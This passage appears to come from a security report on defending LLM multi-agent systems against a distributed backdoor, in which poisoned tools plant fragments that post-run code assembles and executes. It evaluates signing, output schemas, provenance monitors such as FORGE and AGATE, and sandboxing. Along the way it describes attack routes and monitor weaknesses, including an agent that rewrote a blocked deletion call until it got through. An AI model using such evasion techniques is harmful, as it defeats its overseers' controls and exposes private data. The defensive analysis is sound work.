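The company should fail closed wherever post-run software can execute what it receives, because time-outs may not be accidental. The attacker in this threat model controls some of the tools' output and may be able to cause time-outs by returning an enormous observation. If time-outs happened only by chance, failing closed would take about 167 hours of review for each attack it stopped, and many companies would sensibly choose to fail open. Failing open is also easier to justify for a plain archive, which only stores the text.

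Failing closed lets an attacker delay the company's reports. For a single query, this gives the attacker little new power, because someone who controls the Salaries tool can already make the query fail by returning an error. The delay matters more if many teams share one detector and a single slow run holds up all of them. The operator can prevent that by setting a time limit for each run.

A held run also needs a deadline. Schneider points out that a promise of eventual access is not a safety property, because access may still come however long someone has waited. With a fixed time limit, everyone can see when the promise has been broken. If the deadline passes without a decision, the gate can discard the run and prompt the department head to resubmit the query. It should not release the run, because an attacker could then get a run released just by waiting.

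### When the operator overrides the alarm

A gate can fail even when its detector works as designed, because reviewers may not examine the alarms. At the rates in the company's example, a reviewer sees about eleven false alarms for every real one. Each alarm also keeps a department waiting for its figures, so the reviewer may start to release runs without examining them. If the reviewer does this for nine in ten alarms, the share of attacks that the company stops falls from 99.5% to about 10%.

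The limit that Hempel and colleagues place on their oracle would also be useful here. After an alarm, a reviewer could be allowed to release the two project names and totals, but not the full memory. The report would then go out on time without the fragments. Releasing the full memory could require a second person's approval, with both names recorded in the log.

The gate should also limit who can approve a release. The threat model of Fernandez Arias and colleagues assumes that the attacker cannot change the enforcement mechanism, which includes any button that overrides the gate. The employee who maintains the reporting scripts is well placed to install an assembler, so that employee should not also be able to release the memory the assembler needs.

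## Which safeguards work without recognising the attack?

The gate on the salary query depends on a detector that misses some attacks and on reviewers who may stop checking. Other safeguards work without recognising an attack because they remove something the attacker needs. The distributed backdoor fails if the attacker cannot poison a tool, cannot get extra text into an agent's memory, or cannot make post-run software execute that text.

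### Control over the tools

Signing and pinning make it harder to change a tool after the company has approved it. The publisher signs each version with a private key, and the company's software checks the signature with the matching public key. To pin a tool, the company records the hash of the version it reviewed and refuses to load anything with a different hash. If an attacker takes over the supplier of the Salaries tool and releases a poisoned update, the company keeps running the old version until someone has reviewed the new one.

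Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, designed such a scheme for MCP, where a publisher can change an approved tool without the customer noticing (a "rug pull"). Every change to the tool's definition (its description, permissions, and input and output formats) requires a new signed version, which the user has to approve. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends checking the signature both when the software loads the tool and when an agent calls it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, also recommends a permanent log of all versions, which would help investigators establish which version was running when a fragment arrived.

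A valid signature shows who published a tool, and a matching hash shows that the tool has not changed, but neither shows that it is safe. A tool that was malicious from its first version passes both checks, and OX Security found that most of the MCP servers it flagged had been malicious from the start. Pinning also leaves the company to decide whether each update is safe, which again requires recognising an attack. Updates that fix security flaws have to wait for this review too.

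If the tool runs on its publisher's servers, the company can pin the definition it receives but not the code that answers its requests. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a provider changes the server code of a wallpaper tool so that it also uploads financial documents, but leaves the version number at 1.0. They propose that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of its requests and replies. This hash doesn't detect code changes that leave the contract the same. For example, a Salaries tool that starts adding a fragment to a text field still returns text in that field.

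*MCP-38* describes an attacker who buys the expired domain of a trusted tool, so every customer connects to the attacker's server. The attacker could copy the tool's old signed definition unchanged, and its signature would still be valid.

A company can avoid this by running the tool's code itself, if the publisher makes the code available. It can then pin the wrapper and its libraries, but the tool runs on the company's machine, where it may be able to read the agents' memories. The operator can prevent this by isolating the Salaries wrapper in a container or virtual machine that has no access to other files and only one connection, to the database. The wrapper then can't copy the pay table to another computer or read the other sub-agents' memories. It can still return any text, so the attacker can still deliver fragments and false salaries.

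### Control over what a tool returns

An output schema is a fixed description of the fields a tool may return. A small program between the wrapper and the sub-agent copies those fields and drops everything else.

Suppose the schema for the Salaries tool allows only a name from the company's own staff list and a whole number from 0 to 500,000. Employee 117, Ana Ruiz (an invented name), earns 61,000.

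| What the wrapper returns | What the sub-agent receives |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz, 61,000 | Ana Ruiz, 61,000 |
| Ana Ruiz, 61,000, and a fragment | Ana Ruiz, 61,000 |
| Ana Ruiz, and an instruction in place of the salary | Nothing, because the row is invalid |
| Ana Ruiz, 16,000 | Ana Ruiz, 16,000 |

In the second row, the fragment never reaches the sub-agent's memory, so the assembler is missing one fragment and executes nothing. The program that applied the schema did not need to inspect the extra text or detect that it was encrypted.

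The last row passes because 16,000 is a valid number, so the manager still reports the false total for Alder. A narrower range would not help much, since the attacker can pick any salary that someone at the company might earn.

The schema has to take effect before the sub-agent saves the observation, or the assembler can find the original text in memory. The operator also has to write the schema instead of accepting whatever format the tool declares. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested tool outputs whose format had changed slightly to include fields containing instructions, and 38% of these attempts succeeded when there was no format check. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends similar strictness for tool definitions, where an attacker can also put instructions.

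A schema would probably suit many of the tools in the study by Fernandez Arias and colleagues, which return database tables or structured data about weather and places. The poisoned wrappers add each fragment after the genuine result, so a program that copied only the expected fields should drop it, though the researchers did not test this. A schema is much less useful for a news article or a project description, because a field that accepts any text will also accept a fragment.

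### Control over what a value can influence

Provenance tracking can restrict text that a schema cannot. The software records where each value came from and uses that record to limit what the value may influence.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE, which they first presented in February 2026. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an agent acts, FORGE checks the action against rules written in Datalog, a database language in which every check ends with a definite answer. One set of rules, slightly simplified, is:

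Tainted(*e*) if Untrusted(*e*)

Tainted(*e*) if DependsOn(*e*, *d*) and Tainted(*d*)

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

The HasSecret label spreads from event to event in the same way as Tainted. Suppose someone has edited Birch's project description to tell the agents to email the salaries to an outside address. The Projects sub-agent's report depends on that description, so it is tainted, and the Salaries sub-agent's report contains secrets. The manager reads both, so if it then tries to send an email outside the company, the monitor blocks the email without having to find the instruction in the description.

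Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so FORGE treats each reply as depending on everything in the history the model received. This makes the rule very broad. If the department head had asked the manager to email the totals to an outside auditor, the monitor would refuse that too.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this cost on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used to test KAIROS. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times with GPT-4o to compare two policies. The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The more selective provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In every row below except the first, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

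| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The tool filter is a simple alternative in which a language model reads the user's request and selects the tools the agent may use. Replacing the filter with the provenance policy lowers attack success by about two percentage points, but it also lowers success on ordinary tasks by 11 points. That may be worthwhile for an agent with access to everyone's salary, but the filter seems the better choice for less sensitive work. The test used one of the benchmark's standard attacks, which does not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better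 against any of these safeguards.

The effect on task success and running time also depends on the rules. On an airline customer-service benchmark whose rules came from the airline's own policy, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. In a system of five agents that assess drug risks, FORGE eliminated all 40 unauthorised drug-database queries that the agents had made in 15 trials. The agents still answered all 15 questions correctly but took about 13% longer.

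FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about events and their dependencies. The trusted computing base therefore includes the monitor and the code that intercepts actions and tracks dependencies. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy correctly expresses what the user wants. FORGE covers the agent framework's tool calls and common web libraries, but code that opens a network connection at a lower level can bypass it.

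*AGATE* (September 2026) describes a system that also tracks who authorised an action. By default, a user's approval applies only to the exact details of one request, expires after 30 minutes and works at most three times. A claim in a document that the user has approved a refund doesn't count as an approval. AGATE traces data by comparing the contents of each tool call with text the agent read earlier. It doesn't use a language model to make its decisions.

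AGATE's trusted components are its decision-making code, the adapters that connect it to agent frameworks, the operator's settings, and its stored records of approvals, sources and evidence. It also relies on the framework to intercept tool calls and accurately report approvals.

No reliable figure exists for how much AGATE reduces attacks. The paper's 153 attack records are scenarios the researchers ran, not attacks AGATE stopped. The closest thing to a comparison is a set of 12 scenarios involving business tools. The agent made the targeted tool call in all 12 on a framework where AGATE could only record its findings, and in 2 on a framework where AGATE could refuse calls. But the instruction carrying the scenario's contents reached the agent only on the first framework, so the difference may have little to do with AGATE.

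One of those two calls was legitimate. In the other, the agent's memory contained a false note that the user had approved permanently deleting emails. AGATE blocked a call, the agent rewrote the details, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. This is a basic weakness of tracing data by matching text, since even a small rewrite can break the match.

AGATE also interfered with ordinary work, refusing at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five of the eight refusals came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, which is hard to avoid when processing files. The paper doesn't report how many tasks failed as a result.

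A cruder approach is to withdraw dangerous tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to establish when this works. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and does so no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text, the agent leaks nothing that the reference agent would not. This assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing.

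If the agent's memory already contains private data, it is too late to withdraw the tools after the agent has read an untrusted email, even if it has not yet read a secret. Withdrawing them in time also prevents the agent from using them later, for example to reply to the email. Dongol excludes poisoned tools and multi-agent systems, so the proof does not cover the salary query.

### Layered controls between agents

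Paul and Nandy combined four controls and reported that the success rate of prompt injection fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. They presented the study at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

They built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 different texts for each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran the attacks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and used the highest success rate of the three. The table shows where the injected text entered or what it targeted.

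| Control | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Manager's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

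Two of the controls try to recognise attacks. The anomaly detector looks for unusual communication, and the filter includes a classifier trained to spot instructions. The filter also checks each message's format and length, but the study does not test those checks without the classifier. Limited permissions and signed messages do not depend on recognising attacks, but limited permissions reduced attacks through tool output only from 43% to 34%, and signed messages had no effect on them. The combined result is therefore weak evidence for safeguards that work without recognising the attack.

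A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has followed an injected instruction can still sign its own messages. Paul and Nandy also attach a record of which agents contributed to each message. This might help, but they do not explain how the recipient uses the record to reject a message with a valid signature.

The headline figure does not quite match the table. There were three kinds of attack in the first and last categories and four in each of the others, so the average with all four controls should be

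(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%,

not 4.2%. The same calculation without the controls gives the stated 31.2%. Either way the reduction is large, but the attack texts stayed the same when the controls were added, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an attacker who adapted could do better.

The paper does not report how many ordinary tasks the system completed with the controls on. The filter's classifier has a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of harmless 15-message runs would have at least one message wrongly flagged.

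### Why these results may not apply to a distributed backdoor

Only one study in this section, by Fernandez Arias and colleagues, included fragments joined after a run, and it tested detectors, not restrictions. AGATE's scenarios spread harm over several operations, but in them no separate program joins fragments after the agents have finished. The FORGE tests involved injected instructions and broken rules during the run, and Paul and Nandy excluded compromised suppliers.

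In those tests, an agent had to do something forbidden, which gave the monitor an action to refuse. No agent does anything forbidden in a distributed backdoor, so FORGE and AGATE could check every tool call in the run correctly and find no reason to refuse any.

When an agent asks to write or edit a protected memory file, AGATE holds the change as a draft until the operator approves it. In the distributed backdoor, however, the surrounding software saves each observation automatically, so there may be no request for AGATE to hold.

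An operator could extend FORGE to treat releasing memory to the reporting software as an action and deny it if the memory depends on an untrusted tool. Every sub-agent's memory contains tool output, so this rule would block every run unless the operator trusted the tools or removed the raw output first. For the salary query, a schema would be simpler.

### Control over post-run code

Honest post-run software can follow a simple rule: never execute text taken from memory. An assembler is built to break that rule, so the operator has to run post-run software in an environment where the rule can't be broken. The reporting software for the salary query only needs to put two project names and two totals on a page, so a template language that can insert values, but cannot start programs or run text as code, is enough. If the company uses a general programming language instead, someone has to check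 the script and every library it loads.

Stored objects need a loader that accepts only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists. This protects uncompromised software from a crafted file, but it does not stop an assembler. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the similar point that, in agent systems, replacing a compromised model does not remove a malicious skill, and deleting a harmful email does not clean up memory that an attacker has already altered.

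The operator can also limit the damage if a payload does run:

| What the operator removes | What the payload can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Send the salary table out directly | Change or delete files, or leave a copy for another program to send |
| Access to the agents' memories and the log | Read the salary table there | Read the released totals and change other files |
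| Permission to write outside the report folder | Change or delete the company's other files | Put a false total in the report |

Removing network access is not enough, because the payload may leave a file that a backup program later copies to an outside service.

Removing access to the memories is a stronger safeguard, because the assembler then has no fragments to join. Like the gate, the restriction has to cover backups and logs, and the maintainer of the reporting scripts must not be able to lift it.
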